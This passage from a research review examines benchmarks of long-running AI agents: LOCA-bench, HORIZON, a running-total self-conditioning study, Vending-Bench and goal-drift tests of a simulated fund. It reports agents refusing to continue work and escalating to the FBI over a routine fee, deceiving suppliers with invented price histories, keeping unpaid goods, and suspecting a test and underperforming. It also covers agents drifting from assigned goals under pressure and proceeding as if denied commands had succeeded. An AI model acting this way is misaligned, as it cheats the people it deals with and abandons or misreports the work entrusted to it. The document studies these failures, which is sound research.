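Calling tools from code has the strongest support, because it helped all four models tested. Claude's score rose from 34.0% to 40.0%, and to 49.3% with Anthropic's own implementation. The model writes a program that fetches every page, filters the results and returns only the matches. This also changes what the test measures, because an agent that never has the long product list in its context can't lose track of it. A higher score may therefore come from avoiding the memory problem rather than from better memory.

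A scaffold with more features did not always help. In Anthropic's Claude Agent software, which includes compaction and subagents, Claude-4.5-Opus scored only 26.7%. In some runs it started subagents without the tools they needed, wasted much of its context on them, and eventually made up some of the missing details. The same model can therefore look much better or worse at long tasks depending on its scaffold.

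### HORIZON: adding necessary actions

HORIZON, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, lengthens the task itself. It measures length by the intrinsic horizon, the fewest actions an ideal agent needs. The headphone purchase described earlier had an intrinsic horizon of eight.

In depth extension, the tester inserts steps into one task that even an ideal agent can't skip. If *H*(*s*) is the intrinsic horizon at extension level *s*, then

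*H*(*s*) = *H*(1) + Δ(*s*)

where Δ(*s*) is the number of added actions and rises with each level. If the shopper also had to check the delivery date and the return policy before paying, at one action each, the horizon would rise from eight to ten. In HORIZON's operating-system tasks, where the agent types commands into a shell, each level typically adds one or two permission checks. One task requires the agent to make a log file read-only and verify this before making it writable.

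In breadth extension, the tester joins *s* separate tasks into one:

*H*(*s*) = *H*₁ + *H*₂ + … + *H*ₛ + ε(*s*)

Here *H*₁ to *H*ₛ are the horizons of the separate tasks, and ε(*s*) is the number, possibly zero, of extra actions needed to coordinate them. Two eight-action purchases would need at least 16 actions, or 17 if the agent needed one more to check that the second order had not changed the first.

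The level *s* is confusing because it has two meanings. Wang and colleagues define it as the largest number of nested subgoals or decisions on any path through the task, so a straight sequence has a level of one however long it is. But they also use it for the number of tasks joined together. Four unrelated errands then have a level of four, although joining them doesn't increase their dependency depth.

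### Where success breaks down

Wang and colleagues collected 3,132 runs, of which 1,995 failed. They identify the models as GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet in the text, but one caption with matching success rates lists older models.

| Domain | Extension | Levels | Runs | Overall success | Where success collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | Breadth | 1–4 | 767 | 24.1% | At very low levels |
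| Operating system | Depth | 1–8 | 2,146 | 40.3% | At later levels |
| Databases | Depth | 1–8 | 84 | 36.9% | At later levels |
| Robot arms | Breadth | 1–5 | 135 | 42.2% | After the smallest increase |

The overall success rates combine all levels, so they can't rank the domains by difficulty. Wang and colleagues read the last column as evidence that each domain has its own breaking point. But the two domains that collapsed early both used breadth extension, while the two that lasted longer used depth extension, though one caption describes the database tasks as joined subtasks too, which would blur this contrast. Moving from level one to level two roughly doubles the work if the tester joins two tasks, but adds only one to three actions if the tester inserts a step. Some of the difference between domains may therefore come from the size of the increments. Plotting success against the number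 of necessary actions instead of the level would help check this.

The choice of starting tasks also affects the curves. For the website and operating system tasks, Wang and colleagues kept only those that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run. As with the screening by Chen and colleagues, some of these successes were probably lucky, so part of the decline would have appeared even if the tasks had stayed the same length.

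In breadth extension, error compounding guarantees some decline even if coordination adds no difficulty. In the robot results, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% at the shortest setting to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as the tasks grew. This drop is far larger than compounding predicts, since five independent tasks with a 92.6% success rate each would all succeed 68% of the time. The estimates are rough because, judging by the rates and their spread, they appear to come from only nine tasks, each attempted three times per setting.

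This excess seems to arise because the joined tasks interfere with each other. In one run, the plan sends an arm to pick up a second cube while its gripper is still holding the first. Context loss during the run can't be the cause, because the agent writes its entire plan before the robot moves.

Joining tasks can also create problems that the separate tasks did not have. One web run combined a question about customers' opinions of a Sephora brush with two questions about the user's orders. The agent was already in the right online shop, but it decided it had to visit Sephora's own site, reached an error page and kept retrying the same address. It is hard to tell from the score whether this was a failure of coordination or a result of unclear wording.

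Wang and colleagues also observe that the gap between the two models narrows at high levels in three of the domains, and take this to suggest that larger models alone won't solve the problem. A floor effect would produce the same narrowing. In LOCA-bench, by contrast, the stronger models pulled ahead of most of the others as the environment grew.

### Seven kinds of failure

Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven categories to find out why runs fail. They consider the last three in the table rare in short tasks.

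| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | The system denies a command permission, and the agent carries on as if it had worked |
| Instruction | Told to change all file permissions "except those of mine", the agent changes every file |
| False assumption | The agent invents a database column because other databases usually have one |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before the data transfer is complete |
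| Catastrophic forgetting | Told never to touch the payments data, the agent later proposes deleting an index there |
| History error accumulation | An early table omits a filter, and all later analyses reuse the table |
| Memory limitation | The agent loses figures it read earlier because the history outgrew the window |

In this report's terms, catastrophic forgetting and memory limitation are both forms of context loss. In catastrophic forgetting the information is usually still in the window, whereas in memory limitation the scaffold has cut or summarised it. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) classify failures differently in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, using a taxonomy they derived from 27 papers on benchmarks and agent failures.

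A language model labeled the failures at scale, classing 64.9% of the GPT model's failures and 46.5% of the Claude model's as planning errors. Memory limitation was the second most common category for GPT, at 18.3%, but accounted for only 2.2% of Claude's failures, behind environment errors (32.5%) and instruction errors (16.5%). In the robot tasks, planning errors made up 94.9% of failures, but the agent's only job there was to write a plan, so few other kinds of error were possible.

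Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures, including catastrophic forgetting, become dominant as tasks get longer. Their data only partly support this. Planning errors are the largest category overall, but the published breakdowns are by domain and model, not by extension level, so they don't show whether the mix of failures changes with length. Catastrophic forgetting is also uncommon. Memory limitation, false assumptions and catastrophic forgetting together account for 20.8% of GPT's failures, and memory limitation alone accounts for 18.3%, so forgetting accounts for at most 2.5%. The same calculation gives at most 4.4% for Claude.

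Even a breakdown by level would need careful reading, because a category's share of failures can change when its frequency does not. Suppose environment errors cause 10 of every 100 runs to fail at any length, while planning errors cause 10 of every 100 short runs and 60 of every 100 long ones to fail. Environment errors then make up 50% of failures in short runs but 14% in long runs, although they are equally common in both.

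Wang and colleagues stress that several categories can apply to the same run, since a forgotten constraint may lead to a bad plan. But the judge's prompt on their project page calls for one primary failure type, so a run in which forgetting caused a planning error counts towards only one of the two. Their rule for labelling the printed examples makes forgetting especially easy to miss, because the check for a violated explicit constraint, which counts as an instruction error, comes before the check for forgetting. If the judge followed the same order, it would have labelled many forgotten constraints as instruction errors.

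Memory limitation may have the opposite problem. It accounts for 24.6% of GPT's failures in the operating-system tasks. But each level adds only one or two checks, so even level eight adds only about 14 actions. Those would probably not fill a current model's context window unless the commands printed a lot of text or the scaffold cut the history early. Without token counts for these runs, it is doubtful that every failure with this label involved information that was no longer in the context.

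A judge that evaluates one run at a time can also miss a cause that many runs share. In three of the printed shell runs, the agent abandons its task and counts the files in the system directory /etc. Wang and colleagues attribute one of these failures to accumulated errors in the history, although the agent switches tasks at the fourth step. A shared cause in the set-up, such as an example in the prompt, seems at least as likely.

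### How far to trust the judge

Two experts independently labelled 40 failed runs, and Wang and colleagues compared the model judge with one human annotator on 40 failed runs. They report agreement as kappa, a statistic that corrects for matches expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of runs with matching labels, and *p*ₑ is the share that would match by chance if each annotator kept the same overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

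Suppose two annotators each attribute 50% of the runs to planning errors, 30% to environment errors, 10% to instruction errors and 10% to memory limitations. They would agree by chance on 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 36% of the runs. If they agree on 30 of 40 runs, kappa is (0.75 − 0.36) / 0.64 = 0.61. If they agree on 36 of 40, it is 0.84. The published values are also 0.61 for the pair of experts and 0.84 for the human and the judge, although the real mix of labels may have been different.

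With 40 runs, both values are uncertain. Under the mix above, the rough 95% intervals are 0.40 to 0.82 for the experts and 0.70 to 0.99 for the judge. The data support the claims that the labels are better than chance and that the judge can reproduce one person's labels fairly well. They don't show that the judge is more consistent than a second expert would be, because the intervals overlap. High agreement with one annotator can also mean that the judge reproduces that person's labeling habits. If the same runs were used to calibrate the judge, 0.84 probably overstates its agreement on new runs.

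The check is weakest for the rare categories. If 2.5% of failures involve catastrophic forgetting, a random sample of 40 contains about one. History error accumulation made up 0.1% of the operating-system failures and did not appear in the other domains, so such a sample would most likely contain none. Forty runs across four domains also leave about ten per domain. The sample can give some confidence in the large share of planning errors, but almost none in the judge's ability to recognise the failures that depend most on a long history. A better check would include, say, 50 suspected cases of each category, along with other failures that look similar, and report how often the judge was right for each category.

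Even perfect agreement wouldn't establish the cause of a failure, since annotators who see the outcome can agree on a plausible but wrong explanation. Testing a diagnosis requires an intervention. A tester could restart several copies of a run just before the fatal step, remind half of them of the constraint, and compare the results. If most of the reminded runs succeed and the others still fail, forgetting is a good explanation. The tester could also test the diagnosis by changing the recorded history.

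### Separating reading from acting

LOCA-bench isolates the effect of a larger environment while keeping the request the same, and HORIZON isolates the effect of requiring more actions. Neither isolates the effect of a longer history on an agent that otherwise has the same work to do.

| Design | What the tester increases | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| LOCA-bench | Text in the environment | Necessary actions, records to process, text cut from the window |
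| Depth extension | Necessary steps within one task | Difficulty of the new steps, length of the history |
| Breadth extension | Number of tasks joined | Total work, interference between tasks, clarity of the request |

LOCA-bench's generator could already provide a cleaner comparison, because it controls the amount of irrelevant text separately from the number of courses. A tester could keep the same ten exams and add irrelevant text only to the announcements and emails that the agent has to open anyway. The required spreadsheet and the number of necessary calls would stay the same. A drop in accuracy would then suggest that the amount of text was the problem, either because the agent overlooked something or because the text no longer fit in the context window. Repeating the test with a model whose context window can hold the whole run would rule out the second explanation.

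For depth extension, the useful comparison is between inserted steps that later steps rely on and equally difficult inserted steps whose results are never used again. Both add the same number of actions, but only the first kind requires the agent to carry information forward. For breadth extension, the tester needs to measure the success rate of each task on its own and use those rates to predict the result for the joined task, as studies of chained software tasks do.

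## Repeating one simple operation many times: the experiment of Sinha and colleagues

When a task repeats one easy operation, every step is almost equally hard. If accuracy still falls along the way, the likely cause is the accumulated history of earlier steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built such a task and then rewrote the history to find out which of its features lower accuracy.

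### Keeping a running total

The model receives a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn gives it one or more of the words. It has to look up their values, add them to a running total that starts at zero, and reply with the new total. In the paper's example, the first turn gives "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), so the right reply is 57. The second gives "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), so the right reply is −39.

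Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning (deciding which steps to take, and in what order), knowledge and execution (carrying the steps out). The words in each turn supply the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so models can fail only in execution. They also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect at just looking up words or just adding two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they kept a running total of numbers given to them directly, and faster when they also had to look up the words. The difficulty therefore seems to be keeping the total while doing something else.

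The team scored the replies on task accuracy and turn accuracy. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest update is right, even if the total before it was wrong. If a model writes 58 instead of 57 and then subtracts 96 to get −38, the second turn counts as correct. Without this rule, one early mistake would make every later turn look like a new mistake.

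Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, each did 100 runs with one word per turn and no written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

### From step accuracy to task length

The compounding formula *p*ⁿ also gives the length at which success falls to a chosen threshold *s*. Call that length *H*. Then

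*p*ᴴ = *s*

*H* ln *p* = ln *s*

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

Rounding up gives the first step at which success is below the threshold. Like *p*ⁿ, the formula makes strong assumptions: constant accuracy, independent errors and no recovery.

| Accuracy per step | Success falls below 80% at step | Success falls below 50% at step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 7 |
| 99% | 23 | 69 |
| 99.5% | 45 | 139 |
| 99.9% | 224 | 693 |
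| 99.99% | 2,232 | 6,932 |

When *p* is close to 1, ln *p* is close to −(1 − *p*), so the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length, and so does raising it from 99.5% to 99.75%, a gain half as large. Progress therefore appears to slow on a test of single steps while the achievable length keeps doubling, which is the illusion in the paper's title.

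A short test can therefore make very different models look equal. Suppose one model has 99% accuracy per step and another has 99.9%, and each answers 100 single-step questions. The weaker model will match or beat the stronger one about 40% of the time. On a 500-step task, the weaker model succeeds in under 1% of runs and the stronger one in 61%.

Sinha and colleagues found gaps of this kind when they let models reason first and measured how many words each could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude-4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Solving the formula for *p* gives accuracies per step of 99.99%, 99.95%, 99.94% and 99.81%, which hardly any short test could distinguish. The lengths are somewhat uncertain, since some changed between versions of the paper. A passage from the first version, reproduced by Kellogg (2025),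 gave over 1,000 steps for GPT-5 and 200 for DeepSeek-R1, while the current version gives 2,176 and "over 100".

The formula can also be used to check its own assumption of constant accuracy. A 50% length of 15 turns corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 95.5%, which is hard to reconcile with Qwen3-32B's nearly perfect first turn, and turn accuracy did fall as the runs went on. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) replaces the constant error rate with one that grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken. Even slow growth can greatly shorten the 50% length. If the error rate starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.01 percentage points per step, it is only 1.1% at step 100, but the 50% length drops from 693 steps to about 108.

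### The same turn with different histories

Turn accuracy may fall because the text gets longer, because it contains more of the model's own mistakes, or both. In an ordinary run the two increase together, so observing more runs can't separate their effects.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of the history's length from the effect of errors in it by replacing the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format. They chose what share of these replies were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Because the number of earlier turns was always the same, any difference in accuracy must come from what the history contained. The comparison also removes a smaller problem, that later additions involve larger numbers because totals tend to move away from zero.

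In an invented example, a model scores 99% on the first turn, 92% at turn 100 after a history without errors, and 75% at turn 100 after a history in which half the replies are wrong. The 7-point drop comes with the length of the run, and the further 17-point drop comes from the errors in the history.

The paper's measured curves showed both effects. When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. As the share of wrong replies in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its earlier ones.

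Larger models lost less accuracy as the task got longer. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but wrong replies in the history still lowered their accuracy. According to one caption, self-conditioning increases with model size. Part of that increase may occur because a model that starts near 100% can lose more points than one whose accuracy is already low.

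The proposed explanation is that a language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, and a likely continuation of a list of wrong totals is another wrong total. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The scoring could also contribute to the effect. If a model noticed a wrong total and restored the right one, turn accuracy as defined would count the correction as a mistake, and a history with more errors gives the model more chances to make such corrections. This probably explains little of the effect, because even the large models couldn't add up more than six words in a turn without writing out their reasoning, so they could hardly have rebuilt a total of 99.

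Peng and colleagues also take the experiment as evidence that the content of a history matters as well as its length. They point to a similar control in repeated games where players choose between cooperating and acting in their own interest. When researchers kept the prompt equally long but replaced the visible history with invented records of cooperation, much of the models' cooperation returned.

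### Reasoning before the answer

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues turned on the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier reply was wrong.

They suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for correct answers, which may weaken their tendency to continue whatever the text contains. The set-up also removed the reasoning of earlier turns from the history, so each turn started fresh. The team read the reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers, so the models presumably rebuilt the total from the words, which were all still in the context. That is a sensible way to get the right answer, but it avoids what the task was meant to test, and an agent whose early history has been compacted could not do the same.

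Gemma3 models, which are ordinary models, still got worse as the error rate rose, even when they were asked to think step by step. This result is less clean, because the models stopped reasoning unless the history showed reasoning for every earlier turn. The testers had to generate that reasoning with a program, since changing only the final answers would have left correct reasoning followed by wrong totals.

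Telling models to recheck their earlier total helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner. It did almost nothing for the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked much better, because in this task the next total depends only on the last one. The shopping agent that forgot its new-only condition would have lost that condition even sooner under this method.

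### Is a running total too artificial?

Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world, where an agent has many possible actions and often several correct plans. Formatting errors also complicate the claim that the models' errors are purely errors of execution. Roughly a tenth of replies broke the required format, and the share was higher for Qwen3-8B, which often wrote its working inside the answer, as in "39 + 51 = 90". Sinha and colleagues call this rate low, but an error rate of about 4.5% per turn would be enough to explain a 50% length of 15 turns. Formatting errors should matter less for the turn-100 comparison, since the artificial histories all showed the right format.

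Sinha and colleagues respond to the criticism that their experiment is artificial by citing annotated failures of agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They looked for cases in which an agent kept repeating earlier mistakes, and estimate that 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resemble self-conditioning.

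I would not put much weight on these percentages. An agent that can't do a task will also keep trying the same thing, and there was no comparison with a corrected history. Sinha and colleagues themselves warn that judging whether a step in such tasks was correct is subjective.

Another objection is that the task permits no recovery. A run counts as failed after its first mistake, so task accuracy doesn't measure what an agent gains by recovering. The size of that gain depends on the model and the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary ones on problems that reward step-by-step work, but that ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions.

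The running total also involves no tools. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tests an agent that has them, based on gpt-oss-120b. The agent computes an MD5 hash, a 32-character fingerprint of a text, through 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier ones. The tools do the arithmetic, and the model only has to call them in order and carry four large numbers from call to call. On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct (62%), which is what a constant accuracy of about 99.75% per call would give. But another 71 runs on the same servers never produced an answer. Some of these were aborted development runs, so leaving out all 71 overstates the model's reliability, and counting them all as failures understates it.

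The errors were not independent, either. Seven of the longer runs skipped the same eight rounds, 40 to 47, of the algorithm's 64, and no successful run did. Sinha and colleagues suggest that dropping earlier reasoning may protect a model from its past errors, but in Pai and Xian's runs, success collapsed when the earlier reasoning was missing from the context. Earlier reasoning can evidently serve as working memory as well as cause further errors. Pai and Xian did not vary the errors in the history, so their runs show that a model can carry a state through many tool calls, but not that self-conditioning is absent when it does.

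### Later tests of the effect

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, ran the closest follow-up. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed 400 short records. For each one, it wrote how many records it had seen so far, added two numbers, and said whether the record's code had appeared before. The count was right at all 8,000 steps across 20 runs. Serval then replaced the count once with a number 10 too high. All 20 runs continued from the wrong number without correcting it. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

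This differs from self-conditioning. A model that goes from 110 to 111 when the true value is 101 starts from a wrong value but updates it correctly, so the turn would count as correct when measuring turn accuracy. As Serval notes, the flawless count doesn't contradict the declining totals, because adding one is much easier than looking up a number and adding it.

Recognition of repeated codes did get worse. To check whether earlier errors were responsible, Serval looked only at steps with no earlier mistakes of any kind. The error rate still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps in the first half of the run to 5 in 385 in the second. Eight errors are very few, and some late repeats were harder because the code had first appeared further back. Still, the result suggests that accuracy can fall late in a run even without earlier mistakes.

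Thinking probably does not reliably remove the effect. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models competition maths problems, each with a wrong solution, and told the models to check that solution before solving the problem themselves. The figures below are simple averages of the published scores on four problem sets containing 60 problems in total.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
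|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

Qwen3-32B lost 16 points, although the thinking models of its family had been unaffected on the running total. The drafts were full attempts at the same problem, which give a model far more to imitate than a list of old totals. Telling the model that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. The drops for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are small, and with only 60 problems I would not conclude much from them. Gemini was also already close to the maximum score. The drafts came from a few open-weight models, so the errors shown to GPT-5 and Gemini were not their own.

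In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found larger losses in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with performance dropping by up to 38% in maths and 40% in coding when mistakes appeared in the conversation. In their tests of earlier assistant mistakes, the model faces the same question again after one or more wrong answers to it, so it can fail just by repeating an old answer. When each turn adds a new number, there is no earlier answer to the same question to repeat. Training on conversations with deliberately inserted errors made small models considerably more robust, so the weakness seems to depend at least partly on training.

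The evidence for self-conditioning is good for models that answer directly and mixed for open-weight reasoning models. The question is open for current frontier models that reason before they answer, because none of these studies repeats the turn-100 comparison on one.

The running total in this experiment exists only in the conversation, so correcting the history corrects everything, but an agent's mistake can also remain in a file or a database. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) varies the record and the state of the world separately, and finds that removing an error from the history hurts performance if the error remains in the world. For example, if an agent has written a wrong field name into a schema, deleting that step from its history leaves the schema wrong and removes the agent's best clue to the problem. To measure self-conditioning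 in an agent, a tester therefore has to repair the files along with the history, and also run the agent with only the files or only the history repaired.

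## Long simulations and changes of goal: Vending-Bench, goal-drift tests and UltraHorizon

The running-total task can't test for drift because nothing in it tempts an agent away from its instructions. Vending-Bench comes closer to testing for drift by leaving an agent in charge of a small business for months of simulated time. Goal-drift tests give the agent a goal and then pressure it to abandon that goal. In UltraHorizon, the agent investigates hidden rules and may hold on to a wrong early guess. In all of these, a poor result can also mean that the agent was bad at the job from the start.

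### A simulated vending business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a simulated vending machine business built by the researchers' company, Andon Labs. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It looks for wholesalers, orders goods by email, and instructs a second agent to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each of these jobs is easy. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula based on price, weekday, season and weather determines how much customers buy. The score is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold goods.

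A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Most runs use about 25 million tokens, but this figure probably counts the same text many times. At each step the model receives a context window containing the last 30,000 tokens of history, so 1,000 replies could involve reading up to 30 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took an average of 51 simulated days to fill the window, and its runs lasted roughly 120 days, so its full history was probably only a few times the size of the window. The agent can also save notes outside the window.

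Andon Labs planned five runs per model. The last two columns give the average day sales stopped and the average day the context window filled up.

| Model | Mean net worth | Worst run | Sales stop | Window full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 71 | 57 |
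| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

A person who had never seen the task played for five hours and finished with $844. Sonnet did much better on average, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and in one it sold nothing.

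### Collapses and the context window

Many of the collapses began with the same small mistake. A wholesaler's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent told its helper to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. The helper reported an error. The agent could have waited or checked again, but in Sonnet's shortest run it declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. For hundreds of messages after that, it refused to continue. An o3-mini agent made the same mistake and later spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool calls in words instead of making them. Recovery was rare, though one Gemini 2.0 Flash agent noticed the date on an old email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

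Backlund and Petersson tested whether such breakdowns coincide with a full context window. The correlation between the last two columns of the table is only 0.167 across the nine models, and they conclude that memory limits are not the cause. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, repeats this conclusion.

The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion because it depends on Gemini 2.0 Pro. That model's row seems to come from a single run, since its average and worst results are identical for both net worth and units sold. Without it, the correlation among the other eight models is 0.81. This higher correlation doesn't show that a full window causes collapses either. An agent that uses few messages per simulated day will reach both points later, and the averages mix runs that failed within days with runs that lasted for months.

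Backlund and Petersson also argue that sales often stopped well after the window had filled, when the input was no longer growing. This is a good argument against the idea that a growing input confuses the model. But once the window is full, the scaffold discards old messages, so context loss could also explain failures after that point. Their experiment with different window sizes is more informative. GPT-4o mini did worse with larger windows, even though they preserve more of the history. This result is only suggestive, because the experiment used one fairly weak model and five noisy runs per setting.

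Some of the failures probably have little to do with length. Haiku's sales stopped after eight days on average, and four of the five Gemini 1.5 Flash runs failed within days without selling anything. A one-week test would have exposed these problems. Runs that begin well and collapse later, as some of o3-mini's did, are better evidence of a long-horizon failure, but error compounding could also explain them. If every order carried the same 5% risk of collapse, 64% of runs would have collapsed after 20 orders. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester would need to compare the collapse rate per order early and late in the run.

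### Vending-Bench 2 and the models of 2026

Vending-Bench 2, the successor to Vending-Bench, runs for a simulated year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds dishonest suppliers, delayed or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds.

GPT-6 Astra leads the September 2026 leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, with an average of $15,515 ± $1,074 over five runs. Claude Opus 5 has $11,182 ± $2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7 has $10,937 ± $1,181, which are too close to rank with confidence. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, from six runs each.

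The margins on the leaderboard suggest that early collapses have become rare among the leading models. For the top five models, the margins are between 7% and 19% of the average. If one of five runs had ended near zero, the margin would be more than 20%, whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. A collapse as late as November could still go unnoticed, because the agent would keep most of the money it had already earned.

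Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's average. The gap may have little to do with drift, because an agent that consistently follows a mediocre strategy all year also ends up far below $63,000.

An agent can also end with a low balance because it recognises the test, without forgetting anything or drifting from its goal. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude Fable 5.2 finished twelfth. The model recalled details from the benchmark's paper, suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints were part of the test, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Some caution was sensible, since suppliers in the test do cheat and go bankrupt.

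The balance also doesn't measure the agent's conduct. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers. For example, Opus invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors but earned much less. It is debatable whether the deception counts as drift. The instructions tell the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance, so an agent that lies to suppliers from the first day may be following its assigned goal.

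### Assigning a goal and pushing against it

Drift is easier to measure when the agent has one clear goal and every departure from it is recorded numerically. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put an agent in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the context, gives it a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is one quarter, in which the agent receives news and prices and can trade. One group of stocks serves the assigned goal, and the other serves a competing goal, in this case profit.

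In the pressure setting, the agent receives emails from dissatisfied clients and staff, news of more successful competitors and distracting technical questions. If it starts buying the wrong stocks, it also sees articles that praise the change. None of the messages contains a direct order to change its goal.

In the goal-switching setting, the system prompt assigns a temporary goal. For example, the prompt may tell the agent to pursue profit until the fund reaches a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. The agent has to notice for itself when to switch. The temporary phase lasts up to 64 steps, and the next ten steps count towards the score. Some runs add pressure during these ten steps.

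A baseline run uses the same assigned goal without pressure, a temporary goal or any initial holdings, to show what the agent does when nothing pulls it away. Let *b* be the share of its available money that the agent puts into goal-aligned stocks in the baseline run, and *e* the same share in the test run. Then

drift through action = max(0, *b* − *e*)

If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. After a temporary phase the agent also owns stocks that it should now sell. Let *k* be the share of the final portfolio still in those stocks, and *k*₀ the corresponding share in the baseline run:

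drift through inaction = max(0, *k* − *k*₀)

An agent scores 0.25 if 30% of its portfolio is still in the old stocks, compared with 5% in the baseline run. The two scores can differ widely. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right new stocks after the switch but increasingly failed to sell the old ones as the temporary phase grew longer.

Because the formulas turn negative differences into zero, random variation alone can produce a positive average. Suppose every run, with or without pressure, has an equal chance of putting 75% or 85% into aligned stocks. The expected drift score is then 0.025, although the pressure has no effect. A bias that small hardly matters for a score of 0.5, but before interpreting a score of 0.03, a tester should score one set of baseline runs against another.

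Pressure alone had a large effect when the system prompt only stated the goal. Over 30 steps, drift through action reached 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its only goal, and that it should ignore the other one completely, reduced drift considerably in every case. Some of the drift under the first prompt may therefore have come from uncertainty about the instructions. A fund manager told only to "maximise profits" might reasonably give some weight to clients who object to pollution.

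### What length contributes to drift

With goal switching, drift increased as the temporary phase grew longer, even with the stronger prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained close to its goal after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, and showed no drift through action in 240 runs.

A longer temporary phase puts more text between the original goal and the point where it applies again, but it also adds more examples of the agent pursuing the other goal. Arike and colleagues separated these effects by replacing the phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. This greatly reduced drift, except for Haiku's failures to sell. As in the running-total experiment, the content of the history mattered more than its length.

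Arike and colleagues then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift scores rose as they added more of these strings, and they conclude that agents copy patterns in their context. But the result is hard to interpret as drift, because an agent that answers with random characters can't trade and gets the maximum drift score without having adopted another goal. Most correlations between the models' drift in this version and in the original were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

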